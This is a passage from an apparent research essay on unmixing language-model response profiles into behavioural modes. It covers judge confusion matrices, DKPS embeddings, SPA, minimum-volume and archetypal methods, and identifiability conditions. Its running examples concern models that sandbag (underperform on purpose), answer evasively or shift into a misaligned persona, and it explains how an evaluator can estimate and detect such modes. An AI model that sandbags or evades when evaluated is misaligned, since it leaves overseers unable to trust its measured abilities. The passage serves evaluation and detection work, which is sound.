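Profiles usually come from a judge, and judges make mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe these mistakes with a confusion matrix $C$. Its entry $C_{ab}$ is the probability that the judge assigns label $a$ to a response whose true label is $b$. If $x$ is the true profile, the judge's profile is on average

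$$y = Cx = C\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k m_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,(C m_k).$$

The mixing is still linear and the shares are unchanged, but each endmember $m_k$ has moved to $Cm_k$.

Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of correct answers and calls the other 10% vague. It also labels 20% of vague answers and 20% of wrong answers as correct, and makes no other errors. The endmembers from the first table then move as follows:

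| Mode | True profile (correct, vague, wrong) | Judged profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.16, 0.08 |
| Evasive | 0.10, 0.90, 0.00 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.00 |
| Sandbagging | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.12, 0.40 |

A context with 50% honest, 20% evasive and 30% sandbagged answers has the judged profile (0.578, 0.262, 0.160), which is exactly the 50:20:30 mixture of the right-hand column. An analyst who estimates the endmembers from this judge's labels can still get the right shares, but will describe the sandbagging mode as less often wrong than it is. An analyst who combines this judge's labels with endmembers from human labels would get the shares wrong, finding only 20% sandbagging and 60% honesty.

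The errors also move the triangle's corners closer together. In this example, the triangle shrinks to 56% of its original area (the determinant of $C$ is 0.56), so the same amount of sampling noise affects the estimates more. If a judge could not tell vague answers from correct ones at all, the triangle would collapse into a line segment.

An evaluator who knows $C$ can undo the distortion by multiplying the judged profile by $C^{-1}$. Lee and colleagues tested this in a simulation with six grades for 1,000 conference papers, estimating $C$ from 200 papers with known grades. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250. The raw labels gave an average count of 312. The correction brought this down to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

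This correction assumes that the judge's errors depend only on the true label. Unmixing can also tolerate errors that differ between sandbagged and honest answers, because the endmembers then move by different amounts but stay the same across contexts. Problems arise when the judge's errors change from one context to the next.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large changes of this kind between models. It scored each judge by adding the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge recognised, then subtracting one. This is the two-label counterpart of the 56% above. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge no better than chance scores 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. On one of the two subjects tested, correcting both models with the same matrix led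 to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. With a stronger judge on mathematics questions, the two scores were 0.67 and 0.64, so the problem isn't universal.

These were different models, but an evaluator unmixing one model compares different prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is closer to that case. It reports that judges' accuracy on harmful content varied with the type of attack as well as the model under attack, and that many judges were close to random guessing. System prompts and test framings may well have similar effects, so the evaluator needs some human labels from each kind of context.

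The judge's instructions also have to stay fixed. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and settings on a task of marking answers right or wrong. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the leniency rate was 81% with the shortest prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. Changing the prompt halfway through an evaluation could therefore move the corners even if the judge's accuracy barely changed.

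### More features than modes

If an evaluator assumes one mode for each of Larsen's labels (refuse, partial and comply), the endmembers are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the shares are the label frequencies. For the copyrighted passage, unmixing would return 50%, 35% and 15%, but the evaluator would already have determined the modes by choosing the labels.

Three modes can always fit data with three labels, because every possible profile lies in the triangle whose corners are the profiles that always give one label. Features with more categories can show that the mixing model is wrong. For example, Cacioli's tests have ten answer letters, whose frequencies can vary in nine dimensions. If there are only two modes, all the contexts must fall on one straight line in that space, and if there are three, they must fall on one plane. Contexts that are further from the line than sampling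 noise can explain are evidence against two fixed modes. This test requires more contexts than modes, since any two points lie on a line.

The evaluator can also count combinations of features, such as trading and then denying it in Shkolnikov's example. The frequencies of these combinations also mix linearly and add information that the separate rates leave out.

### The Data Kernel Perspective Space

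The Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS) is an existing method for comparing models from their outputs alone, using average embeddings. The evaluator asks each model the same $m$ questions, samples $r$ responses to each, and averages the embeddings for each question, so that each model is represented by a table with $m$ rows. The evaluator then measures the distance between every pair of tables and uses multidimensional scaling to place the models as points in a few dimensions, matching those distances as closely as possible. A "model" can be one system with a particular prompt, as in Helm and colleagues' 100 versions of Gemma, in which case each point represents a context.

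Classical multidimensional scaling with Euclidean distances is a linear projection, so a mixture of two contexts stays on the line between them. But because the table keeps the questions separate, linear mixing of the modes also requires each mode's share to be the same for every question within a context. If a model can be honest on one question and evasive on another, two modes and two questions give four possible corners, and the contexts can fill a square instead of a line segment.

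Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, worked out how many samples the method needs. In the November 2025 version, they show that with high probability, and after a suitable rotation, the error in the positions of $n$ models is at most a cubic polynomial in

$$\left(\frac{n^3}{r}\right)^{\frac{1}{2}-\delta},$$

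where $\delta$ is any number between 0 and ½ and the polynomial has no constant term. The error therefore shrinks to zero if $r$ grows faster than $n^3$. Doubling the number of contexts takes eight times as many samples per question to keep the same guarantee. The number of questions does not matter, as long as the variability of the responses stays below a fixed limit.

For 100 system prompts, $n^3$ is a million, so the guarantee would require far more samples than anyone is likely to collect. In practice, the errors seem to be much smaller than the bound. When Acharyya and colleagues resampled responses from Gemma 2 2B with $n = 10$, the average error was 0.0023 and the bound was 10.75. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) also point out in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* that one response per question is enough at temperature zero, because the response never varies.

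The theorem has a further drawback for unmixing, because it uses the square root of the usual distance. If two contexts are at distance 1 and an even mixture is halfway between them, the square roots of the three distances are 1, 0.71 and 0.71. These are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the mixture no longer lies on the line between the contexts. Each additional mixture also needs another dimension, although the theorem assumes that the number of dimensions stays fixed as $n$ grows. Unmixing should therefore use the usual distance, as both 2026 papers by Helm and coauthors do.

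Even a perfect map would give the positions of the contexts but not the modes they contain. In the jailbreak study, Helm and colleagues also mapped 82 models from 24 providers and found three clusters, with 67, 12 and 3 members, which they describe as "roughly three behavioral modes". Models in the same cluster have similar average answers, so each cluster could consist of models that mix honest, evasive and other responses in similar proportions.

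DKPS also requires all contexts to share the same questions, so it can't be used with separate item batches. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) removes this restriction by comparing answers to different questions and giving more weight to similar pairs of questions. That would let an evaluator place item batches on one map, though two questions can have similar wording and still differ in difficulty.

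## How do the algorithms find the pure modes?

Suppose an evaluator has measured a response profile for each of $n$ contexts, in a form that mixes linearly. With the profiles side by side as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$, the mixing equation covers all the contexts at once:

$$\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{A} + \text{noise}.$$

The $K$ columns of $\mathbf{M}$ are the endmembers, and each column of $\mathbf{A}$ holds their shares in one context. The evaluator knows only $\mathbf{X}$, and many pairs of $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{A}$ reproduce it, so every algorithm needs a rule for choosing a pair. These rules differ mainly in where the endmembers can lie.

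### Choosing among the observed profiles

The search is easiest when every mode has a pure context. The endmembers are then already in the data, and the algorithm only has to pick $K$ profiles out of $n$. Here are four invented contexts (their letters have nothing to do with the bold letters for matrices):

| Context | Correct | Vague | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
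| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.440 | 0.335 | 0.225 |

A, B and C are pure, and D is a mixture of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C.

N-FINDR looks for the $K$ profiles that enclose the largest volume. After a projection down to $K-1$ dimensions, that volume is

$$V = \frac{1}{(K-1)!}\left|\det\begin{bmatrix}1 & \cdots & 1\\ m_1 & \cdots & m_K\end{bmatrix}\right|,$$

which for three modes is the area of a triangle. The algorithm starts from $K$ random contexts, tries every other context in the place of each corner, keeps any swap that increases the volume, and stops when no swap does. Suppose it starts from A, B and D. If we plot correct against vague answers, their triangle has an area of 0.052. Swapping D for C raises the area to 0.261, exactly five times as much, because one-fifth of D comes from C. Putting a mixture in the place of a pure corner always multiplies the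 volume by the mixture's share of that mode, so a mixture can't beat a pure context.

*Hyperspectral Unmixing with 3D Convolutional Sparse Coding and Projected Simplex Volume Maximization* (2025) calculates the volume from the distances between the corners alone, using a general version of Heron's formula for the area of a triangle. This method would suit an evaluator who has only a table of distances between contexts, such as the one DKPS starts from.

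Vertex component analysis (VCA) uses projections instead of volumes. It projects all the profiles onto a random direction and takes the most extreme one as an endmember. It then draws another random direction at right angles to those already found, and repeats this until it has $K$ endmembers. This works because an average is never more extreme in any direction than the most extreme of the profiles being averaged. The older pixel purity index relies on the same fact. As Bioucas-Dias and colleagues describe it, the index projects the data onto many random directions and counts how often each pixel lands at either extreme.

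Random starts can make an algorithm's results hard to repeat, and *Extending the Unmixing methods to Multispectral Images* (2021) warns of this problem with both N-FINDR and VCA.

### The successive projection algorithm by hand

The successive projection algorithm (SPA) involves no randomness. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) traces it to work by Araújo and colleagues on spectroscopy, and divides it into two steps that alternate. The selection step takes the longest profile, where length is the ordinary Euclidean length of the vector. The projection step removes from every profile the part that points in the direction just selected. If $u$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, a profile $x$ keeps the squared length

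$$\|x\|^2 - (u^\top x)^2.$$

For the four contexts, the squared lengths at each selection are:

| Selection | A | B | C | D | SPA picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.735 | 0.356 | C |
| Second | 0.652 | 0.621 | 0 | 0.274 | A |
| Third | 0 | 0.570 | 0 | 0.051 | B |

SPA picks C first because it has the largest squared length, $0.05^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.85^2 = 0.735$. The projection then reduces C to zero but hardly changes A, whose profile points in a very different direction. A is now the longest, so SPA picks it second. Once SPA has removed A's direction too, B is much longer than D, so SPA picks B third.

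SPA never selects D, because a weighted average can't be longer than its longest ingredient, and after each projection D is still the same weighted average of what is left of A, B and C. The same reasoning applies to any mixture. In the last round A and C are zero, so D is 0.3 times B and its squared length is 0.09 times B's. The order of selection has no meaning, since with slightly different numbers SPA would have found B before A.

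According to *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (2024), SPA needs only about one matrix-vector product per endmember and selects the same columns as QR factorisation with column pivoting, a standard routine in numerical linear algebra. SPA is also safer than VCA when the data are noisy. According to *Successive Projection Algorithm Robust to Outliers* (2019), the main difference is that VCA selects by position along a single line, which is not robust to noise. SPA has a proven error bound, but *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it covers only rather small amounts of noise.

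However, a single bad context can give SPA a false endmember. Suppose a formatting fault in a fifth context led the judge to mark every answer wrong, giving the profile (0, 0, 1). No profile of frequencies is longer than that, so SPA would pick it first. After the projection, C would have a squared length of only 0.0125, so SPA would pick A and B next. One of the three endmembers would then be the result of a bug. The bug would at least be easy to find, because these methods return real contexts as endmembers and the evaluator can read the transcripts behind them.

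When no context is pure, however, every profile that these methods could return is a mixture.

### Fitting the smallest simplex around the data

Minimum-volume methods drop the requirement of pure contexts. Suppose A, B and C are still the pure modes, but the evaluator has only six contexts, each an 80:20 mixture of two of them:

| Mixture | Correct | Vague | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
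| 20% A, 80% B | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 80% B, 20% C | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 20% B, 80% C | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 80% C, 20% A | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 20% C, 80% A | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

SPA would return three of these rows. But two of the six points lie on each side of the true triangle, and the three lines through those pairs cross at A, B and C. The true triangle is also the smallest one that contains all six points. Craig turned this into a general rule in the early 1990s: choose the least-volume simplex with $K$ corners that contains the data. Its corners can lie outside the data.

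Craig's own algorithm moves one side of the simplex at a time, holding the others in place, to reduce the volume as far as the data allow. The problem is NP-hard, so there is no quick way to be sure of the best answer. Lin, Chi and colleagues (2015) avoid calculating volumes in *A Fast Hyperplane-Based Minimum-Volume Enclosing Simplex Algorithm for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* by working much as we did with the six contexts. They start from the $K$ purest pixels, find $K-1$ pixels close to each side of the simplex, fit a flat surface through each set, and take the points where the surfaces meet as the endmembers.

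This approach is useful only when there are at least three modes. With two modes, the smallest simplex containing the data is the line segment between the two most extreme contexts. If sandbagging shares range from 30% to 70%, a minimum-volume fit returns the 30% and 70% contexts as the modes, just as SPA would. An evaluator who wants only to separate honest answers from sandbagged ones therefore gains nothing over the simpler methods.

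Noise causes a different problem. If sampling error throws one context outside the true simplex, a strict fit has to stretch to include it. The algorithm SISAL tolerates such points at a price. Any simplex assigns shares to points outside it as well, but some of those shares are negative. SISAL therefore minimises

$$\log|\det \mathbf{M}| + \lambda \times (\text{total size of the negative shares}),$$

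where the analyst sets $\lambda$, and a very large $\lambda$ brings back the strict fit.

Bioucas-Dias and colleagues compared SISAL and another minimum-volume method with N-FINDR and VCA on simulated images, each with five materials and 5,000 pixels. All four did very well when the images contained pure pixels. When no pixel contained more than 80% of any material, the two minimum-volume methods still did well, but N-FINDR and VCA did much worse. When nearly all the pixels were thorough mixtures of all five materials, none of the methods gave acceptable results, because no pixels lay near the sides of the simplex to fix its position.

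### Maximising the volume of the shares

Many minimum-volume methods balance the volume against the quality of the fit:

$$\min_{\mathbf{M},\mathbf{A}}\ \|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{M}\mathbf{A}\|^2 + \lambda \log\det(\mathbf{M}^\top\mathbf{M} + \delta\mathbf{I}),$$

where the small constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithm finite. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, show how this penalty can distort the endmembers. One of their test images contains mostly water, soil and trees. Water is dark, so shrinking its spectrum reduces the volume a lot and barely worsens the fit. With $\lambda = 1$, the method estimated that water reflects nothing at all in 24 of the wavelength bands, although no such band should exist, and with $\lambda = 50$ the number rose to 36. On another image, $\lambda = 50$ made one endmember collapse to zero.

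An alternative to minimising the volume of the endmembers $\mathbf{M}$ is to maximise the volume of the shares, $\det(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top)$, which is large when different modes dominate different contexts. Without noise, the two criteria are equivalent, because any change that shrinks $\mathbf{M}$ but keeps $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{A}$ the same must expand $\mathbf{A}$ by the same factor. With noise, they produce different errors. A strong minimum-volume penalty pulls the endmembers inward, while a strong maximum-volume penalty pushes each context towards a single mode and eventually sorts the contexts into groups of equal size.

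In tests on synthetic data with five known materials, the maximum-volume method recovered the endmembers best when the shares added up to one, as they do for response profiles. The tendency towards equal groups would be a drawback for an evaluator, who may well be looking for a mode that appears in only a few contexts. Vu Thanh and Gillis propose a normalised variant without this tendency, but it is not known whether its solution is unique.

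### Archetypal analysis

According to Alcacer and colleagues, Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman got the idea for archetypal analysis from a project on ozone in the lower atmosphere. The computer models often took 24 hours to simulate 24 hours of weather and chemistry, so the researchers could model only a few days and had to decide which ones.

The method builds each endmember, or archetype, as a weighted average of observed profiles. Bauckhage (2014), in *A Note on Archetypal Analysis and the Approximation of Convex Hulls*, writes the objective as

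$$\min_{\mathbf{A},\mathbf{B}}\ \|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{A}\|^2,$$

where both $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ are column-stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every column adds up to one. Each column of $\mathbf{B}$ gives the weights that turn the $n$ contexts into one archetype, so $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{B}$ takes the place of $\mathbf{M}$. The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ holds the shares, as before.

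The algorithm starts from $K$ provisional archetypes and alternates between two steps. With the archetypes fixed, it finds the shares that best reproduce each context. With the shares fixed, it adjusts the weights in $\mathbf{B}$, one archetype at a time. It stops when the error no longer falls. Each step is a convex problem, in which any local minimum is also the best solution, but the joint problem is not convex. Different starting points can therefore lead to different archetypes, so analysts usually run the algorithm several times. Starting from contexts that are far apart also helps.

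Archetypes are weighted averages of the observed profiles, so they can't lie outside the data's convex hull. Fitting pushes them as far outward as the hull allows, because a larger simplex covers more contexts. Cutler and Breiman proved that the best archetypes lie on the hull's boundary whenever $K$ is greater than one. If the sandbagging shares range from 30% to 70%, the two archetypes end up at 30% and 70%. The six 80:20 contexts form a hexagon, and no triangle inside a hexagon can cover it, so three archetypes always leave some error. Six archetypes fit perfectly, but they are the same as the six contexts.

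Archetypal analysis can be more accurate than simply picking observed profiles. In an idealised calculation by Bauckhage, picking profiles one by one to maximise the volume achieves $K/(K+1)$ of the accuracy of full archetypal analysis, which is 75% for three archetypes and over 90% for more than ten. Archetypal analysis also has versions designed for counts, which are what an evaluator has. The squared error above treats a context with 20 samples like one with 2,000. Alcacer and colleagues describe weighted versions, which can give the larger sample more influence, and probabilistic versions, which replace the squared error with a likelihood for count data.

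Relaxed versions let the archetypes leave the hull. One lets an archetype's weights add up to slightly more or less than one. This makes little sense with raw frequencies, because weights that add up to 1.05 give answer frequencies that add up to 105%. If the analyst first subtracts the average profile from the data, the same weights move the archetype 5% further from the centre, as intended.

*Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis* (De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues, 2019) keeps the sum of the weights at one but allows slightly negative weights, down to a limit of $-\varepsilon$. A weight of 1.75 on the 70% context and −0.75 on the 30% context would give a profile that is 100% sandbagged. The algorithm starts with $\varepsilon$ close to zero and doubles it for as long as the fit improves appreciably. This doesn't help with only two modes, because two archetypes inside the hull already fit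 perfectly, so the algorithm stops almost at once. With the hexagon, the fit does improve as the triangle grows.

The methods were compared on simulated data with seven endmembers, ten measurements per point and no noise. The error score was the angle between true and estimated endmembers, scaled from 0 (identical direction) to 100 (opposite). When no point contained more than 80% of any endmember, near-convex archetypal analysis had an average error of 0.37, compared with 1.70 for the better of two minimum-volume settings and 7.40 for a close relative of SPA. When the data included pure points, the relative of SPA was almost exact and beat the other methods in 17 of 25 trials. The choice of method should therefore depend on how pure the purest contexts are likely to be. For each mode, an evaluator can make purer contexts more likely by designing some to elicit that mode strongly.

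### Nonnegative matrix factorisation

All of these methods are restricted forms of nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{M},\mathbf{A}}\ \|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{M}\mathbf{A}\|^2 \quad \text{with } \mathbf{M}\ge 0 \text{ and } \mathbf{A}\ge 0.$$

The algorithm usually alternates between improving $\mathbf{M}$ with $\mathbf{A}$ fixed and improving $\mathbf{A}$ with $\mathbf{M}$ fixed. For answer frequencies, the analyst can scale each endmember to sum to one, and if the fit is exact, the shares then also sum to one.

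Non-negativity alone does not determine a unique set of modes. For the four contexts at the start, NMF could return A, B and C as the endmembers, with D as 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. It could also return each answer type as a separate mode, with shares of 44%, 33.5% and 22.5% for D. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, and which one the analyst gets depends on the algorithm's starting point.

Each of the other methods adds a condition that plain NMF lacks. SPA solves "separable" NMF, in which the columns of $\mathbf{M}$ must be columns of $\mathbf{X}$. Archetypal analysis requires the columns of $\mathbf{M}$ to be weighted averages of the columns of $\mathbf{X}$, and the minimum-volume methods choose the smallest simplex that fits. Each condition is a guess about how the contexts arose, and uniqueness theorems give the cases in which that guess leads to the true modes.

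### Estimating the shares

SPA, N-FINDR and VCA return only endmembers, so the evaluator still has to find the shares. The standard method is fully constrained least squares, which looks for the mixture closest to each observed profile $x$:

$$\min_a\ \|x-\mathbf{M}a\|^2 \quad \text{with } a_k \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_k a_k = 1.$$

The fit is exact if the profile lies inside the simplex and the simplex spans every dimension. Otherwise, the method returns the shares for the point in the simplex nearest the profile.

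The constraints keep the shares meaningful but introduce a bias. Take the invented honest, evasive and sandbagging endmembers from the first table of modes, and suppose the model is entirely honest. In 50 samples we expect 40 correct answers, 5 vague ones and 5 wrong ones. If one batch has 43, 5 and 2, the only shares that fit exactly are 115% honest and −15% sandbagging, so constrained least squares gives 0% sandbagging. If another batch has 37, 5 and 8, it gives 15%. The sampling errors in the two batches cancel out, but the average estimate is 7.5% sandbagging instead of zero. An evaluator who wants to know whether a mode occurs at all should pool the counts before estimating the shares, or average the shares without the non-negativity constraint.

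Errors in the endmembers cause errors in the shares. If the estimated honest and sandbagging endmembers are actually contexts with 30% and 70% sandbagging, the method will fit both contexts perfectly but estimate their sandbagging shares as 0% and 100%.

### How many modes?

Every method so far takes $K$ as given. Rasti and colleagues warn that a wrong value can considerably increase the error, and that estimating $K$ is "not a trivial task".

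One way to estimate $K$, the number of modes, is to count dimensions, since mixtures of $K$ modes can fill only $K-1$ of them. The analyst measures how much the data vary in each direction and counts the directions where the variation exceeds a threshold. The threshold is needed because noise adds some variation in every direction. An evaluator can set it more easily than someone analysing a satellite image, because the sampling noise follows from the number of samples. For example, a frequency of 0.5 from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.05. The count will still be too low if two modes always rise and fall together, or if there are more modes than answer types. It will be too high if the endmembers drift between contexts, since the drift adds dimensions.

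Another approach is to fit the model with one mode, then two, then three, and look for the point where the reconstruction error stops falling sharply, but there may be no such point. When Alcacer and colleagues applied archetypal analysis to voting records from the US Congress, the fit improved steadily with each added archetype. For the six 80:20 contexts, the error of archetypal analysis keeps falling until there are six archetypes, twice the number of modes. Drawing new samples from the same contexts helps a little, because an extra mode that reduces the error on the old samples but not on the new ones was fitting noise. It won't help with the 80:20 contexts, where the extra archetypes fit real differences between contexts.

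Stability is a third criterion. The analyst runs the algorithm from many random starts and keeps the largest $K$ for which every run finds the same endmembers. This worked well on Alcacer and colleagues' laboratory mixtures of propanol, butanol and pentanol, where three archetypes were stable and matched the three alcohols. It worked less well on their data on the beaks of two finch species. Two archetypes mainly separated the species, but three were also stable, so the rule would have chosen three, even though the third mostly described variation within one species.

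The rule is also useless for algorithms without random starts, such as SPA, which return the same endmembers on every run whether or not $K$ is right. The analyst can instead resample the contexts, run the algorithm on each new set and measure how much the endmembers change.

Another approach is to choose a larger $K$ than seems necessary and merge the results afterwards. Vu Thanh and Gillis requested six endmembers in the image of water, soil and trees. The maximum-volume method returned three kinds of tree and two kinds of soil, and adding up the shares within each material gave a cleaner map of the water than requesting only three endmembers did. *Unsupervised hyperspectral data mining and bioimaging by information entropy* (2022) runs N-FINDR's volume search for every number of endmembers from 2 to 20, which yields 209 candidates to compare. With a language model, the evaluator would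 have to read the responses to decide which estimated modes to merge.

### The methods compared

| Method | Assumption | Endmembers it returns | Likely failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-FINDR, VCA, SPA | Every mode has a pure context | Observed profiles | Returns mixtures if no context is pure, and outliers if there are any |
| Minimum volume | Some contexts lie near every side of the simplex | Points that may lie outside the data | Noise inflates a strict fit; a strong penalty shrinks weak endmembers |
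| Maximum volume | Same as minimum volume | Points that may lie outside the data | A strong penalty forces contexts into single modes, in groups of equal size |
| Archetypal analysis | The most extreme contexts are nearly pure | Weighted averages of observed profiles | Makes the modes look too similar; results vary with the starting point |
| Near-convex archetypal analysis | The pure modes lie a little way outside the data | Points near the convex hull, inside or outside | Stops too early if a smaller simplex already fits |
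| Plain NMF | Endmembers and shares are not negative | Any non-negative profiles that fit | Very different answers fit equally well |

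## When do the observed mixtures determine the modes?

An algorithm can fit the profiles perfectly and still return the wrong modes, because a different set of modes in different shares may fit them just as well. The modes are identifiable only if exactly one set of modes and shares fits the profiles, ignoring the order in which the modes are listed. Drawing infinitely many samples from every context would remove sampling noise but not this ambiguity, so we can treat the profiles as exact.

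### How the same profiles fit many sets of modes

The honest and sandbagging modes in the first table have the profiles (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.10, 0.50). If the sandbagging share ranges from 30% to 70% across contexts, every context has 10% vague answers and between 52% and 68% correct ones. Any two modes with 10% vague answers fit these data if one is correct in 68% to 90% of samples and the other in 0% to 52%.

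The estimated shares vary just as much. In the context with the profile (0.54, 0.10, 0.36), the true sandbagging share is 65%, but the estimate could be anything from 21% to 95%, depending on which two modes the analyst picks. Adding more contexts from the same range doesn't narrow this interval.

The same freedom exists with more modes. If $\mathbf{Q}$ is an invertible matrix whose columns each add up to one, then

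$$\mathbf{M}\mathbf{A} = (\mathbf{M}\mathbf{Q})(\mathbf{Q}^{-1}\mathbf{A}),$$

so $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{Q}^{-1}\mathbf{A}$ are a second set of endmembers and shares that reproduces the same profiles. The second set is valid as long as it contains no negative frequencies or shares. Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues (2008), in *Theorems on Positive Data*, start from the fact that $\mathbf{Q}$ and $\mathbf{Q}^{-1}$ can both be free of negative entries only if $\mathbf{Q}$ merely reorders (or rescales) the modes. Every real alternative therefore involves subtraction. Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, give a simple case, which replaces one endmember with

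$$m_K' = (1+s)\,m_K - s\,m_1, \qquad s \ge 0.$$

If we subtract some of the sandbagging mode from the honest one in this way, with $s = 0.25$, the honest mode becomes 90% correct and never wrong. We can't subtract any more, because its frequency of wrong answers would become negative.

Zeros limit these alternatives, because subtracting a positive amount from a zero makes it negative. A zero share means that a mode is absent from a context, and a zero in an endmember means that a mode never gives a certain type of answer. Most conditions for identifiability specify where such zeros must occur.

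Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2019), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, prove that with only as many contexts as modes, there are infinitely many solutions if two contexts differ and one context contains every mode. Qi, van der Heijden and Prins (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models*, prove that latent class analysis of two-way tables, the end-member analysis that geologists use on sediments, and a common topic model all have a unique solution exactly when nonnegative matrix factorisation does, so switching to one of these methods doesn't remove the ambiguity. They illustrate this with a survey table that classifies five education groups by how thoroughly they read, drawing two triangles around the same five points to show two different solutions.

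Whether the mixtures determine the modes therefore also depends on the rule the analyst uses to choose a solution, such as taking the smallest simplex. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* that the same mixtures may be identifiable under one rule and not under another. Each condition guarantees identifiability only when combined with a suitable rule.

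### Separability: a pure context for every mode

The strongest condition on the contexts is separability, which means that every mode has at least one pure context. The corners of the true simplex are then among the observed profiles. Any simplex that contains the data must contain these corners, so the smallest such simplex is the true one. An evaluator would not have to know in advance which contexts are pure.

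Fu and colleagues call separability relatively restrictive. It can be reasonable in remote sensing, because a lake may fill thousands of pixels. For a language model, it is more plausible for some modes than for others. Some prompts produce the same behaviour almost every time. In Larsen's experiment, for example, none of the self-harm requests was unstable. Easy questions that give the model no reason to lie probably also bring out the honest mode almost alone. The persona-shifted mode is harder to isolate. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time across their selected questions, so an evaluator might not find any question that brings out only that mode.

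The error is small if the purest context is nearly pure. If that context contains 90% sandbagging and 10% honest answers, the estimated sandbagging endmember is (0.44, 0.10, 0.46) instead of (0.40, 0.10, 0.50). But if it contains only 20% sandbagging, the estimate is (0.72, 0.10, 0.18), and the method would then estimate 50% sandbagging in a context that has 10%.

An evaluator could try to create a pure context by telling the model to underperform. But if the model fails differently when instructed than when it underperforms on its own, the resulting profile would be the wrong corner.

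The evaluator could also fix the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts that a model refused about half the time, although whether it refused barely varied among answers that followed the same chain. If the evaluator treats the prompt and one fixed chain as a context, a behaviour that the model shows only sometimes on the prompt alone can appear in every answer from that context. However, one chain may lead to only a narrow range of the mode's answers, so the evaluator would have to pool many chains that led to the same behaviour. A chain that determines whether the model complies also may not determine whether it answers honestly.

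The samples alone can't confirm that a context is pure, since any profile can also be written as a mixture.

### The sufficiently scattered condition

With three or more modes, the evaluator can do without pure contexts if the shares are spread widely enough. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, define the sufficiently scattered condition in two parts. When the shares in each context add up to one, the first part is

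$$\Big\{a : \sum_k a_k = 1,\ \|a\| \le \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\Big\} \subseteq \operatorname{conv}(a_1,\dots,a_n),$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the share vectors of the $n$ contexts and conv is their convex hull. The length $\|a\|$ measures purity: it is 1 for a pure context and smallest for an equal mixture of all the modes. Every possible mixture up to a certain purity must therefore lie within the hull of the contexts.

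For three modes, the shares lie in an equilateral triangle with a pure mode at each corner. The limit is $1/\sqrt{2}$, the length of a 50:50 mixture of two modes, so the set on the left is the disc inscribed in the triangle, touching each side at its midpoint. The contexts' hull must cover this disc but does not have to include the corners.

The second part of the condition rules out ties. In its usual geometric form, it requires that no rotated copy of the triangle also contain all the contexts. If both parts hold, the smallest simplex around the profiles is the true one.

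With two modes, the limit is 1, so the condition requires a pure context for each mode. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) prove in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* that the smallest-simplex rule then succeeds only if pure contexts exist. An evaluator who cares only about honesty and sandbagging may therefore benefit from including a third mode, such as evasion, because contexts that mix the modes in pairs can then determine all three corners.

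Lin and colleagues also work out how strongly one mode must dominate in such pairs. Suppose every pair of modes has two contexts that contain only those modes, with a different one dominant in each. With three modes, the smallest simplex is correct if the dominant share is always above two thirds. With four or more, a share above one half is enough. For the honest, evasive, sandbagging and persona-shifted modes, the evaluator would need 12 such contexts, with the dominant mode making up more than half of each.

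That sounds much easier than finding pure contexts, but the other modes have to be completely absent. In general, as Gillis and Luce note, the condition can hold only if each mode is missing from at least $K-1$ contexts. For a language model, the honest mode is probably the hardest to eliminate. Suppose at least 10% of the answers are honest in every context, but the shares are otherwise well spread. The smallest triangle then has the right honest corner, but its evasive and sandbagging corners are each 10% honest. A context that is 50% honest would appear 44% honest.

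After fitting a model, an evaluator can check whether the estimated shares meet the condition. This check is NP-hard in general, but Gillis and Luce reformulate it so that a commercial optimisation program can handle it. They tested minimum-volume solutions for five hyperspectral images with three to seven materials. Each check took less than 15 seconds, and three of the five solutions passed.

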